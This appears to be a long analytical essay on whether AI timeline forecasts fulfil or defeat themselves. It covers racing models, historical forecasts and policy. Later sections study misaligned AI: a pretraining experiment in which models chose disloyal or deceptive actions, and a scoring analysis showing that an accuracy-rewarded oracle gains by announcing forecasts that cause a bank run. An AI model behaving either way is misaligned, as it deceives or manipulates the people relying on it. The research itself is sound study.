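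The chain broke in several places. Hospitals decide how many radiologists to train, and they kept offering posts, so others could take the places of students who were put off. The software could also do only part of the job. A program that finds strokes on brain scans can't read an X-ray of a child's wrist, and radiologists also talk to patients, advise other doctors and carry out procedures. Hospitals need regulators to approve the software and someone to take responsibility for its mistakes. Doctors also ordered more scans, so radiologists stayed busy even where AI saved them time.

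Hinton's forecast may still have had an effect, since without it there might have been even more applicants and perhaps more posts. But the increase in posts shows that a famous expert's forecast and explicit advice were not enough to shrink a profession whose employers still needed people.

### Young mathematicians

Mathematicians are reacting to AI that already does much of what they trained to do. In *Early Career Researcher Responses to AI in Math*, Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff (October 2026) surveyed 268 graduate students and postdoctoral researchers at nearly 60 institutions. About 70% said their chance of staying in academic mathematics had fallen over the previous couple of months. Almost all respondents answered before 6 October, when OpenAI released hundreds of AI-generated results, so their answers don't reflect that release.

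The survey recorded intentions, and people often stay in careers they have thought of leaving. Worried people may also have been more likely to answer. Respondents already knew about AI's recent results, so the survey doesn't show how much published timelines added. Still, a forecast must play some part, because a 27-year-old choosing a career needs a view of what mathematicians will be doing in twenty years. That view could come from a published timeline, or from seeing AI solve the problem they had planned to spend their doctorate on.

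If many leave, the effect on AI depends on where they go. Those who join AI companies could speed up research there, since mathematical training is useful for designing and analysing learning algorithms. Those who go into finance or schoolteaching wouldn't contribute to AI research, and universities would have fewer people to judge which of AI's results are worth understanding. Universities can't quickly reverse this loss, because training a replacement for someone who leaves after a doctorate takes close to a decade. Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff's survey was conducted too early to show how many will leave.

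## How timelines affect racing

In a race, each rival gains by finishing first and can go faster by giving up some safety. An AI company that skips three months of testing may release its model before a competitor, but it will know less about what the model might do. Extra money and staff can make AI arrive sooner even if every company stays as careful as before. A timeline that makes companies less careful also raises the chance that AI causes a disaster when it arrives.

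### A model of the trade-off

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) sets out a model that later work on AI races often builds on. Each of n teams has a capability c, a random number between 0 and µ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s builds the first AI. That AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s, so the risk of disaster depends only on that team's precautions.

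A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival's AI works, where e is the enmity between teams. At e = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. µ measures how much ability matters compared with recklessness. If µ is 2, the best team is two units ahead of the worst in ability, while abandoning safety completely gains a team one unit.

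Each team picks the safety level that serves it best given what the others do. Armstrong and colleagues worked out the result for three states of knowledge, with safety never going above 1:

- If nobody knows any team's capability, including their own, every team chooses s = µ/(en).
- If each team knows only its own capability, it chooses s = c/(en − e + 1).
- If everyone knows every capability, the winner chooses s = Δ/e, where Δ is its lead over the second team.

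Take two teams with capabilities of 1.4 and 1.0, and let µ = 2 and e = 1. The stronger team always wins, but its safety depends on what the teams know:

| What the teams know | Winner's safety | Chance of disaster | Average chance over all possible capabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 | 0% | 0% |
| Their own capability | 0.7 | 30% | 33% |
| Both capabilities | 0.4 | 60% | 42% |

When the teams know nothing, each has an even chance of winning. A team that lowers its safety by 0.01 raises that chance by half a percentage point, but its AI becomes more dangerous in the half of cases where it would have won anyway. These effects cancel out, so neither team lowers its safety.

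A team that knows it is weak gives up little by taking risks. With a capability of 0.2, it would win only 10% of the time, so it lowers its safety to 0.1. Stronger teams expect this and lower their safety too, though by less.

When both teams' capabilities are known, the size of the stronger team's lead limits how careful it can be. With a lead of 0.4, for example, if the stronger team chose a safety level of 0.7, the weaker team could win with a level just under 0.3. It would prefer that nearly 30% chance of success to losing, which gets it nothing. If the stronger team chooses 0.4 instead, the weaker team would have to abandon safety completely just to draw level, so it has no reason to try.

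In this model, teams that know nothing about capability are always at least as safe as teams that know something. But knowing everyone's capability can be safer than knowing only one's own. With µ = 1 and e = 0.5, the average chance of disaster is 56% when teams know only their own capability and 42% when they also know each other's, because a team that can see it is far ahead can be careful and still win.

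The model is theoretical, and real companies don't choose a safety level once and then wait for the result. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) tested whether people in such a race choose unsafe development because of the level of risk, their taste for risk or their position in the race. As its title indicates, falling behind made people less safe. This fits the case where weak teams take the most risks, although players in an experiment have much less at stake than an AI company.

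### What a published timeline changes

First, teams could learn about their own capabilities from a timeline. Armstrong and colleagues wrote in 2013 that AI researchers knew what resources they had but not how hard AI was, so they were close to the case where nobody knows anything. With a credible forecast of how much computing power AI will need, a company can judge how far its resources will take it. If the forecast also includes estimates of how far ahead each company is, it moves everyone towards the last row of the table.

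A date alone, such as "AGI by 2028", reveals much less, because a company can't tell from it whether it is winning. A detailed scenario such as *AI 2027* reveals more, but companies can already test each other's released models, and they know far more about what drives progress than they did in 2013.

A timeline can also make winning look more valuable. If two teams conclude from it that the first to build AI will dominate the other, e rises. With µ = 2, an increase in e from 0.5 to 1 raises the average chance of disaster from 19% to 33% if each team knows only its own capability, and from 23% to 42% if each also knows the other's. But a forecast that AI will cure diseases everywhere needn't raise e, since the losers benefit too. An article in Lawfare argues that AI competition has no finish line and that rivals quickly copy each other's advances. If that is right, being first is worth less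 than many forecasts suggest.

The effect of having less time is harder to work out, because the model doesn't include time. One way to include it is through µ. If abler teams pull further ahead each year, a shorter race leaves the teams closer together, which means a lower µ. With e = 1, halving µ from 2 to 1 raises the average chance of disaster to 67% when the teams know their own capabilities. But a shorter race may also reduce what a team gains by cutting corners. *To regulate or not* (2019) models a race with a fixed number of rounds, in which unsafe teams move faster by a constant factor. If that factor is 1.5, an unsafe team finishes a 30-round race ten rounds early but a six-round race only two rounds early. If the gaps between teams shrink in the same proportion, the temptation to cut corners is no greater in the shorter race. A shorter timeline is more dangerous when cutting corners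 saves a fixed amount of time, because skipping a three-month test, for example, is much more likely to decide a one-year race than a ten-year race.

Forecasts can also attract new competitors. In the example with µ = 2 and e = 1, going from two teams to five raises the chance of disaster from zero to 60%, even if nobody knows anyone's capability. If a forecast only brings in more money, without making any team less careful, it still speeds up development. Safety researchers then have less time at each level of capability to work out how to make systems of that level safe, as *Against racing to AGI* (2025) points out.

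### When the same forecast slows a race

A forecast can make teams more careful if it makes disaster look worse. Suppose a team values its own success at 10, and both a rival's success and a disaster at 0, so e is 1. A forecast then convinces the team that a disaster would kill everyone, and it lowers its value for disaster to −10. A rival's success is now halfway between disaster and victory, so e falls to 0.5. If both teams change their minds this way, the average chance of disaster falls from 33% to 19% when they know their own capabilities. A frightening timeline may raise e by making victory look decisive and lower it by making disaster look terrible, so the net effect depends on which part readers believe.

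Raising the perceived chance of disaster can also help, depending on what each side expects the other to do. In a simple example, two companies can each race or slow down. Each gets 1 for winning and 0.4 if the other wins, and they are equally likely to win if they make the same choice. A company that races against a slow one always wins. If either races, there is a chance p of a disaster that leaves both with nothing.

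If both companies slow down, each can expect 0.7. A company that breaks away and races gets 1 − p. When both think p is 10%, breaking away is worth 0.9, so they race. If a forecast persuades them that p is 40%, breaking away is worth 0.6, and they can both slow down without a treaty. But if one company is already racing, the other expects 0.42 by joining in and 0.24 by holding back. Joining in is better unless disaster is certain. So a warning might prevent this race from starting, but it could not stop the race without some way for the companies to slow down together. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) suggests that officials in such a position might accept a double-digit risk of losing control of AI because falling behind seemed worse.

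This example also assumes that going slowly is safe. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) separates the danger of training a stronger model from the danger of using the current one, which builds up every month. A company that stays twice as long at each capability level doubles its exposure to the second danger, unless safety research makes each month less dangerous. A forecast that causes a pause is therefore most useful if developers use the pause for safety research.

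### Does talk of a race create one?

Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2018), in *An AI race for strategic advantage*, warned that describing AI development as a race could be harmful even without an actual race, because it gives people a reason to cut corners on safety and makes conflict more likely. They proposed looking for descriptions that encourage cooperation. In later work, ÓhÉigeartaigh called the story of a race between the United States and China for decisive advantage a "dangerous fiction" that could become self-fulfilling.

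Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, by one of ÓhÉigeartaigh's co-authors, gives the evidence for calling the race a fiction. China's main AI plan, the AI+ Initiative, is about spreading AI through industry and does not mention AGI. The Chinese government has not brought the country's computing power under central control, which a state project to build AGI would probably require. When the US government published its AI Action Plan in July 2025, a Chinese participant at a meeting in Shanghai said that the plan's opening line about a race for dominance made it hard to argue for safeguards in China. Talk of a race could plausibly help cause one in this way, by weakening the people in each country who want to slow down. But the remark came from one person, and public plans are weak evidence of what a government is doing in secret.

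One objection is that rivals would race even without such forecasts, because they can see what AI does. Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh acknowledged that talk of a race partly reflected real changes, such as competition for a small pool of researchers. The heads of several Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, say they want to build AGI. American officials could tell from DeepSeek's release of its R1 model in January 2025, without any forecast, that they had a competitor.

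Race talk seems to need some visible progress to be convincing. Sam Altman had no such progress to point to in 2017 when, according to Transformer, citing the *New Yorker*, he told US intelligence officials that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions from the government to keep up. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. Once there is progress, such talk can still affect how people respond to it. R1 could have been a reason to negotiate with China, but David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, said it showed that President Trump had been right to revoke his predecessor's executive order on AI.

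### The missile gap

In the late 1950s, forecasts led many Americans to believe that the Soviet Union was about to have far more intercontinental missiles than the United States. According to the Arms Control Association's *The Missile Gap Myth and Its Progeny*, the CIA projected in late 1957 that the Soviet Union would have 100 such missiles by 1960 and the US Air Force projected 500, but the Soviet Union had deployed only two by the end of that year.

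Part of the error came from confusing what could happen with what probably would. Analysts estimated how many missiles Soviet factories could produce, and the public compared that number with how many the United States planned to build. The Defense Department didn't start giving Congress estimates of what the Soviet Union was likely to do until January 1960. People can make the same mistake with AI timelines when they repeat a date by which AGI is possible as the date when it will arrive.

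The forecasters also had a stake in their estimates. Bird and Bird note in *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*, a history published by the CIA, that the highest estimates came from the Air Force, which stood to gain most from a large Soviet threat. The Army and Navy, which competed with it for money, gave the lowest. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, encouraged the high estimates by boasting about mass production.

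Satellite photographs settled the question. A new American estimate in September 1961, reprinted in the State Department's *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces*, put the number of Soviet launchers at only 10 to 25. Bird and Bird think the United States had probably been ahead since 1959.

Real Soviet advances, as well as the false forecasts, drove the American build-up. The Soviet Union tested an intercontinental missile in August 1957 and launched the satellite Sputnik in October. Bird and Bird credit these events, rather than any estimate, with prompting the United States to start or speed up about a dozen weapons programmes. The forecasts probably mattered most over the next three years, when they made a single clumsy missile look like the start of a large arsenal and gave John F. Kennedy an issue for the 1960 election.

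Correcting the forecast did not end the build-up either. In October 1961, a month after the new estimate, the defence secretary, Robert McNamara, asked for 150 more Minuteman missiles and six more Polaris submarines. *Memorandum from Maj. Smith to Gen. Taylor, October 21* summarised McNamara's reasons, which were that a small force might fail to deter an attack and that a larger one could limit the damage by striking military targets. By 1967, the United States had 1,000 Minuteman launchers (McNamara, 1967, *Mutual Deterrence*). Before Sputnik, President Eisenhower had thought that 20 to 40 long-range missiles would be enough.

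The forecast of a Soviet lead prompted the American build-up, which made that lead less likely. The forecast was therefore self-defeating, but it still sped up the arms race.

### American policy since 2024

In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, issued 32 recommendations. In the first, it asked Congress to fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI and acquire it, MeriTalk reported. The commission defined AGI as systems at least as good as people at every mental task.

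The recommendation depends on a forecast, because nobody had built AGI and a crash programme makes little sense if AGI is fifty years away, but it gives no date. According to The Decoder's *US Congress pushes for Manhattan Project-style AGI program to outpace China*, the commission described the two countries as "neck and neck" across important technologies, which is a claim about observed progress. *Situational Awareness* had called for a huge effort to stay ahead of China five months earlier, but the timing doesn't show that it persuaded the commission, which was already concerned about China. Martina and Tong (2024), in *U.S. Government Commission Pushes Manhattan Project-Style AI Initiative*, noted that the commission proposed no specific investments.

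The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of 2025 called for removing regulations and discouraging states from passing their own. The belief that AGI was near seems to have had little influence on the plan. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, dismissed the idea of imminent AGI as "a distraction, harmful and now effectively proven wrong". Sacks defined winning as having the world run on American technology, a race for customers that would make sense even without AGI.

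Transformer reports that after ChatGPT came out in late 2022, many people in the Biden administration's policy circles came to believe that AGI was near and that whoever built it first would gain a lasting advantage. The administration tried to keep advanced chips out of China, whereas Sacks argued that it was better for Chinese AI to run on American chips. The Biden and Trump administrations both thought they were racing, but their different timelines may help explain why they disagreed about selling chips. This is weak evidence, because the administrations also differed in their politics and their ties to industry, and Biden's first broad chip controls came a month before ChatGPT.

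In 2026 the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, wrote that the real threat to AI safety was letting another country set the global standard. On that view, falling behind is a safety risk, so a warning that AI is dangerous becomes another reason to stay ahead. Vice-President Vance, who had read *AI 2027*, doubted that China would join a pause, which also supports staying ahead. But neither man's statement shows that a forecast changed his mind, and the *Wall Street Journal* reported around the same time that the American and Chinese governments were considering official talks on AI, with Bessent leading the American side.

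## Telling a self-fulfilling forecast from a correct one

Early in 2026 Anthropic announced that it had raised $30 billion from investors and that its programming tool, Claude Code, was bringing in revenue at a rate of more than $2.5 billion a year, nine months after its release. In April the AI Futures Project cited the same revenue figure when it moved its forecast of automated coding earlier. Investment had grown and the forecast date had moved closer, but the investors had committed their money before the April forecast came out, and the tool's success could explain both changes.

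Evidence of fast progress can lead forecasters to announce earlier dates and investors to spend more, so forecasts and progress can move together even if neither affects the other. Statisticians call such evidence a common cause. In November 2026, METR's estimate of Anthropic's pace led Lifland and colleagues to bring their dates forward. Mowshowitz lists Christiano and the interviewer Dwarkesh Patel among others who changed their forecasts around the same time. According to AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026), Anthropic also delayed training its next model that month, and OpenAI then called for a slower pace. If the new forecasts prompted these decisions, they might have been self-defeating. But Anthropic presumably knew how fast it was moving before METR did, and could have decided to wait without reading anyone's timeline.

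Investment can also change the forecast. In August's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) added AI companies' revenue to their methods for predicting when coding will be automated. Investors pay for the computing power these companies need to serve customers, so more investment can raise revenue and make the predicted date earlier.

### The missing comparison

To measure how much a forecast changed the date a capability arrived, a researcher would have to compare the real world with one that had the same evidence, technology and investors, but where nobody published the forecast. Comparing the years before and after publication doesn't work, because the evidence also changes over that time.

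A good track record doesn't settle the matter either. Take the earlier example of an announced date that pulls the arrival of AI towards itself, and let the numbers vary. N is the year a capability would arrive without a forecast, A is the announced year, and k is the strength of the pull:

arrival year = N + k × (A − N)

Suppose a researcher collects many forecasts and finds that when the announced date is a year later, the capability arrives b years later on average. Then

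b = k + (1 − k) × r

where r measures foresight, meaning how many years later N is, on average, when the forecaster announces a date one year later. An institute with no influence and foresight of 0.65 gets b = 0.65. An institute with a pull of 0.3 and foresight of only 0.5 gets 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.5, which is also 0.65. If r is 1, b is 1 however strong the pull is.

If an institute chose its dates at random, r would be zero and b would equal k. No serious institute would do that, so researchers have to look for situations that come close.

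An event study measures something just before and just after publication, in the hope that little else happened in between. It works best if the forecast contains no new evidence and comes out at an arbitrary time. The August update comes fairly close, since its authors said that finishing *AI 2040* had delayed it. But it barely changed the forecast dates, so it may have had little effect. The November update would be a poor choice because it was rushed out in response to METR's report. Event studies also work much better for share and bond prices, which react within days, than for data centres, which take years to build.

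Researchers could also compare equally well-supported forecasts that received different amounts of publicity. In August, Kokotajlo's median date for automated coding was November 2027, Halstead's was January 2029 and Lifland's was January 2030, though they used much the same data. If newspapers in one country happened to quote Kokotajlo and newspapers in another quoted Lifland, researchers could compare what companies in the two countries did next. They might find an effect on spending or hiring, but they would learn much less about the effect on when automated coding arrives, since companies everywhere can soon use the same AI.

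A cruder comparison is between *AI 2027* and Kokotajlo's 2021 blog post "What 2026 Looks Like", which had far fewer readers. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* said that by 2025 the post could pass for a "somewhat garbled but basically reasonable history" of the years since it was written. Kokotajlo could evidently forecast fairly well without a large audience, which makes it more likely that foresight also explains what *AI 2027* got right. But two forecasts are little evidence, and the post did have some influential readers, since OpenAI hired him a year later.

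### Experiments that show people forecasts

Surveys of workers also have the common-cause problem. Hartley, Jolevski and colleagues (2026), in *The Labor Market Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence and Job Loss Fears*, found that American workers put the chance of losing their job to AI within two years at 20% on average. Among those who used AI at work, an extra ten hours of use a week was associated with an estimate 3.2 percentage points higher. These workers may be learning what AI can do from the tools rather than from published forecasts. In the Boston Fed's *Worker survey* (2026), workers who worried about AI were more likely to expect to save less, but the researchers warn that money troubles may explain this.

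Researchers can avoid the problem with a randomised information experiment, in which they show different forecasts to people chosen at random and then compare their beliefs and plans. This is the closest anyone can get to choosing forecast dates at random.

The political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang did this with AI timelines in March 2024. They divided 2,440 American adults into four groups. They told three of the groups that experts expected AI to threaten a wide range of jobs by 2026, 2030 or 2060, and gave the fourth no date. UC Merced's *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (2025) reports that shorter timelines generally didn't make people more worried about losing jobs or more supportive of a basic income, retraining or limits on automation. Together, the three groups given dates worried more than the group without one, but had similar views on policy. UC Merced's *People Don’t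 Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025) adds that only the 2060 date significantly raised worry on its own, perhaps because it seemed more credible than the earlier dates.

A forecast's content may matter more than its date. ScienceBlog describes an experiment in which 1,202 British participants read either that AI would destroy more jobs than it created or that it would create more. Those who read that it would destroy more trusted democratic institutions less and were less willing to get involved in the politics of AI. A forecast of mass unemployment could therefore help fulfil itself by discouraging people who might have pressed for a different policy.

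In *Expecting job replacement by GenAI* (2025), Aoki, Park and colleagues told each of about 4,100 workers in the United States and Japan that, according to a well-known study, AI would replace either 14% or 47% of current jobs. They didn't say when. By their estimates, seeing the higher figure raised a worker's ten-year forecast by only about 3.6 percentage points in Japan and 2.3 in the United States. Around half the workers didn't change their forecast at all. In Japan, 75% of those who saw the higher figure wanted to use AI at work, against 70% of those who saw the lower one. In the United States, the share was 63% in both groups. The Japanese result points towards self-fulfilment, because workers who use AI more will probably hand over more of their work to it.

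Employers might matter more than workers. Brüll, Mäurer and Rostam-Afschar (2025), in *Beliefs about Bots*, surveyed 1,736 German tax advisers. They showed some of them a government research institute's estimates that existing technology could do 100% of a tax clerk's core tasks and 62% of a tax adviser's. Nearly all had guessed lower. Those who saw the estimates for all four occupations in the study raised their own by 9 to 13 percentage points, with these effects on their plans and expectations:

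| Outcome | Effect of the change in beliefs |
|---|---|
| Planned hiring and dismissals | No significant change |
| Expected revenue growth | Up 1.6 percentage points |
| Expected profit growth | Up 2.6 points |
| Expected wage growth | Up 0.3 points |
| Share planning more staff training | Up about 5 points, from 76% |

Brüll and colleagues found no change in the firms' job advertisements either. These employers had good reason not to cut jobs, since Germany had more than three vacancies for every unemployed tax clerk. They did become more open to adopting AI. The estimates described what technology could already do, so a forecast with a date might have had a different effect.

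In these experiments, figures from experts changed participants' beliefs modestly and their plans less, but the participants were not deciding whether to build a $10 billion data centre. The participants in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) were a little closer to the people who make such decisions, because they had training or work experience in machine learning. Short readings did not significantly change their beliefs, although the readings made arguments about AI and were not forecasts as such.

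Experiments like these would also miss part of a public forecast's effect, because participants read the forecast privately. When a forecast is public, competitors may also react to how they expect each other to respond, which can make its effect much stronger. Researchers could test for this by telling half the participants that their rivals had received the same forecast.

### Eighteen months of forecasts

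In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared forecasts with about 18 months of actual progress. Superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting world events, expected much slower progress than occurred, as did the general public. AI experts also underestimated progress, but by less. Company leaders expected progress slightly too early, and what they predicted within six months tended to take six to 18 months.

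Some forecasting errors were very large. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median date for AI to solve a famous open problem in mathematics was about 2054. According to Todd, AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, and by October it had solved hundreds of other important open problems. Todd was more optimistic than most, but in August 2025 he expected AI to take until 2030 to score 97% on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics problems. It had scored 94% by September 2026.

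Self-fulfilment can't explain progress that is faster than forecast. If the pull k is between 0 and 1, a forecast moves the arrival date towards the announced date but never past it, so a capability that came early would have come even earlier without the forecast. Suppose Todd's FrontierMath forecast had a pull of 0.3. Without it, AI would have reached that level in about April 2025, four months before he made the forecast. So the pull must have been weaker than 0.3, and it was probably close to zero, because developers are unlikely to slow down after reading a pessimistic forecast about a benchmark.

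Only the early forecasts, such as those from company leaders and *AI 2027*, could have sped AI up in this way. By August 2026, Lifland and colleagues estimated that progress was running at 70–90% of the pace in *AI 2027*, which was still faster than most forecasters expected. Progress could have been this fast because the scenario attracted money and talent, or the scenario could have come this close because it was based on a better understanding of the trend than most forecasts. Revenue exceeded even the scenario's projection. The leading company in *AI 2027* was earning $38 billion a year by September 2026, while Anthropic was earning about $65 billion.

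Company leaders' success at forecasting also has several possible explanations. They decide how much to spend, and they see models before the public does. They also have reasons to predict fast progress whatever happens, so their forecasts look accurate whenever progress is fast. Todd gives a simpler explanation for the other forecasters' errors. AI had started to improve faster in 2024, and in early 2025 nobody knew whether that would last. Todd's forecasts often fell halfway between the old trend and the new one, but the new trend continued. If most forecasters made the same mistake, their errors on dozens of benchmarks are closer to one piece of evidence than to dozens of independent ones.

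The AI Futures Project's revisions are also hard to interpret. In December 2025, AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) predicted full automation of coding about three to five years later than the group's previous model had. The dates then moved earlier:

| Published | Milestone | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before April 2026 | AI replaces a company's programmers | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
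| April 2026 | The same | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | The same | November 2027 | January 2030 |
| November 2026 | AI replaces a company's researchers | 2027 | 2027 |

The November milestone is harder than the earlier one, so the last change is bigger than it looks. Lifland and colleagues also gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028.

If the group's forecasts had a strong and immediate effect on AI progress, progress should have slowed after the group postponed its predicted dates in December. Instead, progress was fast enough that the group reversed the change within four months. That is evidence against a strong effect, but it isn't decisive. Investors may have ignored the revision, and data centres that opened in 2026 resulted from decisions made when *AI 2027* was new. The group says it changed its mind because of better measurements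 and more capable models, which is probably most of the explanation. To find any effect of the forecasts, a researcher would have to show that people who read them spent more than people who had the same evidence but hadn't read them.

### What Simon and Minsky could not bring about

Herbert Simon, who helped to prove in 1954 that accurate public forecasts can exist, wrongly predicted in 1965 that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. In 1967 Marvin Minsky, who co-founded the AI laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, wrote that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be substantially solved within a generation. Both men were leaders of the field, and the US Defense Department funded AI research at both their universities.

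A credible forecaster and a willing funder were not enough to make the forecast come true. The Cray-2, the fastest computer of 1985, could do about two billion calculations a second. A single AI chip can now do hundreds of thousands of times as many, though less precisely. No budget in 1965 could have bought that much computing power, and researchers also lacked the training methods and data that modern systems depend on. The reaction function was therefore nearly flat, meaning that the forecast could have little effect on the outcome.

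Failed predictions may even have slowed AI research. In 1973 the mathematician James Lighthill criticised the field for failing to deliver what its supporters had promised, and the British government cut funding for it. Bold predictions had probably helped the field attract money, so their overall effect is unclear. Their failure also does not show that today's forecasts have no effect, because developers now know how to use much more money to build more capable models.

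### Predictions in the training data of AI

Researchers can isolate cause and effect when the reader of a prediction is an AI system. Developers first train a language model to predict an enormous amount of text, a stage called pretraining. Some of that text describes AI systems that lie to people or resist being switched off. *Self-fulfilling misalignment data might be poisoning our AI* (Turner, 2025) suggested that a model trained on such descriptions might behave the same way when asked to act as an AI assistant. Misalignment means that an AI pursues something other than what its developers or users want. In Transformer's *Why AI reading science fiction could be a problem*, Turner described self-fulfilling misalignment as still "pretty hypothetical".

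In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested the idea on four models with 6.9 billion parameters each, which is small by current standards. One learned from ordinary web text, and another from web text with most discussion of AI filtered out. The other two learned from ordinary text plus synthetic documents, about 1% of the total, in which AI systems faced difficult choices. The AI behaved badly in one model's documents and well in the other's. The researchers chose these documents, so evidence about real AI progress could not have caused both the predictions and the behaviour.

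They then gave each model thousands of situations, each with a choice between two actions. In one, inspired by a passage in *AI 2027*, a model designing its successor must choose whether to make it loyal to the developers' goals or to its own. The researchers had written synthetic documents for situations like those in the first column below, but none for the questions in the second.

| Text about AI in the training data | Bad choices, covered situations | Bad choices, other situations |
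|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Mostly removed | 31% | 22% |
| Ordinary, plus AI behaving badly | 51% | 40% |
| Ordinary, plus AI behaving well | 9% | 6% |

The good examples had by far the largest effect, and it carried over to situations the documents didn't cover. The bad examples had a small effect that didn't carry over. Removing discussion of AI also helped, but the filter took out neutral discussion as well as frightening stories, so this doesn't show that pessimistic predictions in particular were the cause.

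Tice and colleagues then gave all four models the same further training to make them helpful and safe. When instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model pretrained on good examples still chose badly 9% of the time, against 34% for the ordinary model. But the model pretrained on bad examples now also did better than the ordinary one. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier for later training to correct. When they instead added the bad examples near the end of pretraining, some of the harm lasted.

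The researchers trained each version only once, and choosing between two written answers is very different from what a capable AI agent might do over several days. Leading companies also do much more training after pretraining. Still, the experiment showed under controlled conditions that descriptions of AI can change how an AI behaves. Nobody has shown in the same way that forecasts of AI timelines change what investors do.

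These results concern behaviour rather than capability. A model can learn to choose deceptive answers from a story in which AI assistants deceive people, but it can't learn to run a company from a document predicting that AI will run companies by 2030. The models trained on examples of good behaviour scored two to four percentage points lower on average across seven tests of ability. The results therefore don't support the idea that forecasts of short timelines fulfil themselves.

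They also give forecasters little reason to keep quiet. Kokotajlo asked Turner to make clear that people should still discuss how AI might go wrong. Turner added a note telling readers to intervene on AI training, not on human conversations, and said self-censorship would remove too little text to matter. Tice and colleagues added about five billion tokens, or pieces of words, during the main stage of pretraining, roughly as much text as 75,000 reports of 50,000 words each. Developers can do far more by adding good examples themselves than forecasters can by keeping quiet. In the experiment, adding a tenth as much text near the end of pretraining brought most of the benefit.

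## What an oracle rewarded for accuracy has reason to say

An oracle's developer can choose how to score its answers. The natural choice is a proper scoring rule, which gives a forecaster the best expected score for reporting the probabilities it actually believes. That guarantee depends on the forecast not affecting the outcome. When people act on an oracle's answers, the same rule can reward a false answer that causes a crisis.

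### Scoring a forecast that nobody acts on

The quadratic score is a standard example. Count the result as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Then

score = 1 − 2 × (announced probability − result)²

A forecaster who is certain and right scores 1, one who is certain and wrong scores −1, and one who says 50% scores 0.5 either way.

Suppose a forecaster believes that rain has a 70% chance. Announcing 70% earns 0.82 if it rains and 0.02 if it stays dry, or 0.58 on average. Announcing 60% or 80% earns 0.56 on average. In general, if the true chance is q and the forecaster announces p,

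expected score = 1 − 2q(1 − q) − 2(p − q)²

As in the coin example, part of the error comes from chance and part from the gap between the forecast and the true probability. The forecaster controls only the gap, so it minimizes its expected error only by reporting the probability it believes. Mathematicians call a scoring rule with this property strictly proper.

Some sensible-looking rules lack this property. If a rule gives a score of p when it rains and 1 − p when it doesn't, the same forecaster would expect to score 0.58 by reporting honestly but 0.70 by announcing that rain is certain. The logarithmic score, which is the logarithm of the probability given to whatever happened, is strictly proper. Developers use a version of it to pretrain language models.

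In *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025) point out that most work on scoring rules assumes that forecasts don't affect events. John McCarthy stated this assumption explicitly in a 1956 paper.

### Scoring the bank-run oracle

Oesterheld and colleagues drop that assumption. In their model, the oracle knows the reaction function f, but the person who sets the scoring rule doesn't. The oracle makes whichever announcement has the highest expected score. This theory covers what a score rewards, not whether real training produces an oracle that pursues its score in this way.

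On the bank-run curve, the quadratic score gives these results:

| Announced chance of a run | True chance | Expected score |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 8.2% | 0.844 |
| 10% | 10% | 0.820 |
| 60% | 60% | 0.520 |
| 90% | 90% | 0.820 |
| 95% | 92.8% | 0.865 |
| 100% | 94.6% | 0.892 |

The quadratic score is 1 minus twice the squared error, so the oracle scores highest by announcing that a run is certain, the announcement that earlier had the lowest error. If it announces this instead of 90%, it loses about 0.006 points for inaccuracy but gains 0.078 because the outcome is easier to predict.

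The size of the error is a poor guide to the harm. The announcement is wrong by only 5.4 percentage points, but making it instead of announcing 10% raises the chance of a run by almost 85 percentage points.

The logarithmic score gives an infinite penalty to a forecast of 100% that turns out to be wrong, so an oracle scored that way would never announce 100% here. Its best announcement is about 97%, which makes a run 93.7% likely. The oracle is a little more accurate, but the bank still almost certainly fails.

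*Proper scoring rules don't guarantee predicting fixed points*, an earlier and plainer version of the paper, compares the oracle to a trader who holds many contracts that pay out if a certain candidate wins. If a higher price would persuade voters that the candidate is winning, the trader may gain by overpaying for one more contract, because the contracts the trader already holds become more valuable.

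### Why every strictly proper rule has this problem

Under any scoring rule, an announced probability gets one score if the event happens and another if it doesn't, so its expected score is a straight line when plotted against the true chance. Under a strictly proper rule, every announcement has a different line, and at each true chance the honest announcement's line is the highest. These highest points form a curve that bends upwards and shows an honest forecaster's expected score at each probability.

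For the quadratic score, this curve falls from 1 at 0% to 0.5 at 50% and rises to 1 again at 100%. No strictly proper rule can make it flat, because a flat curve would leave no penalty for lying. An oracle that can influence events therefore has a reason to push their probabilities towards values where an honest forecast scores higher. Hudson (2024), in *Joint Scoring Rules*, describes this as an incentive to make outcomes more extreme. Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, had already shown in a simpler model that strictly proper rules can reward manipulation.

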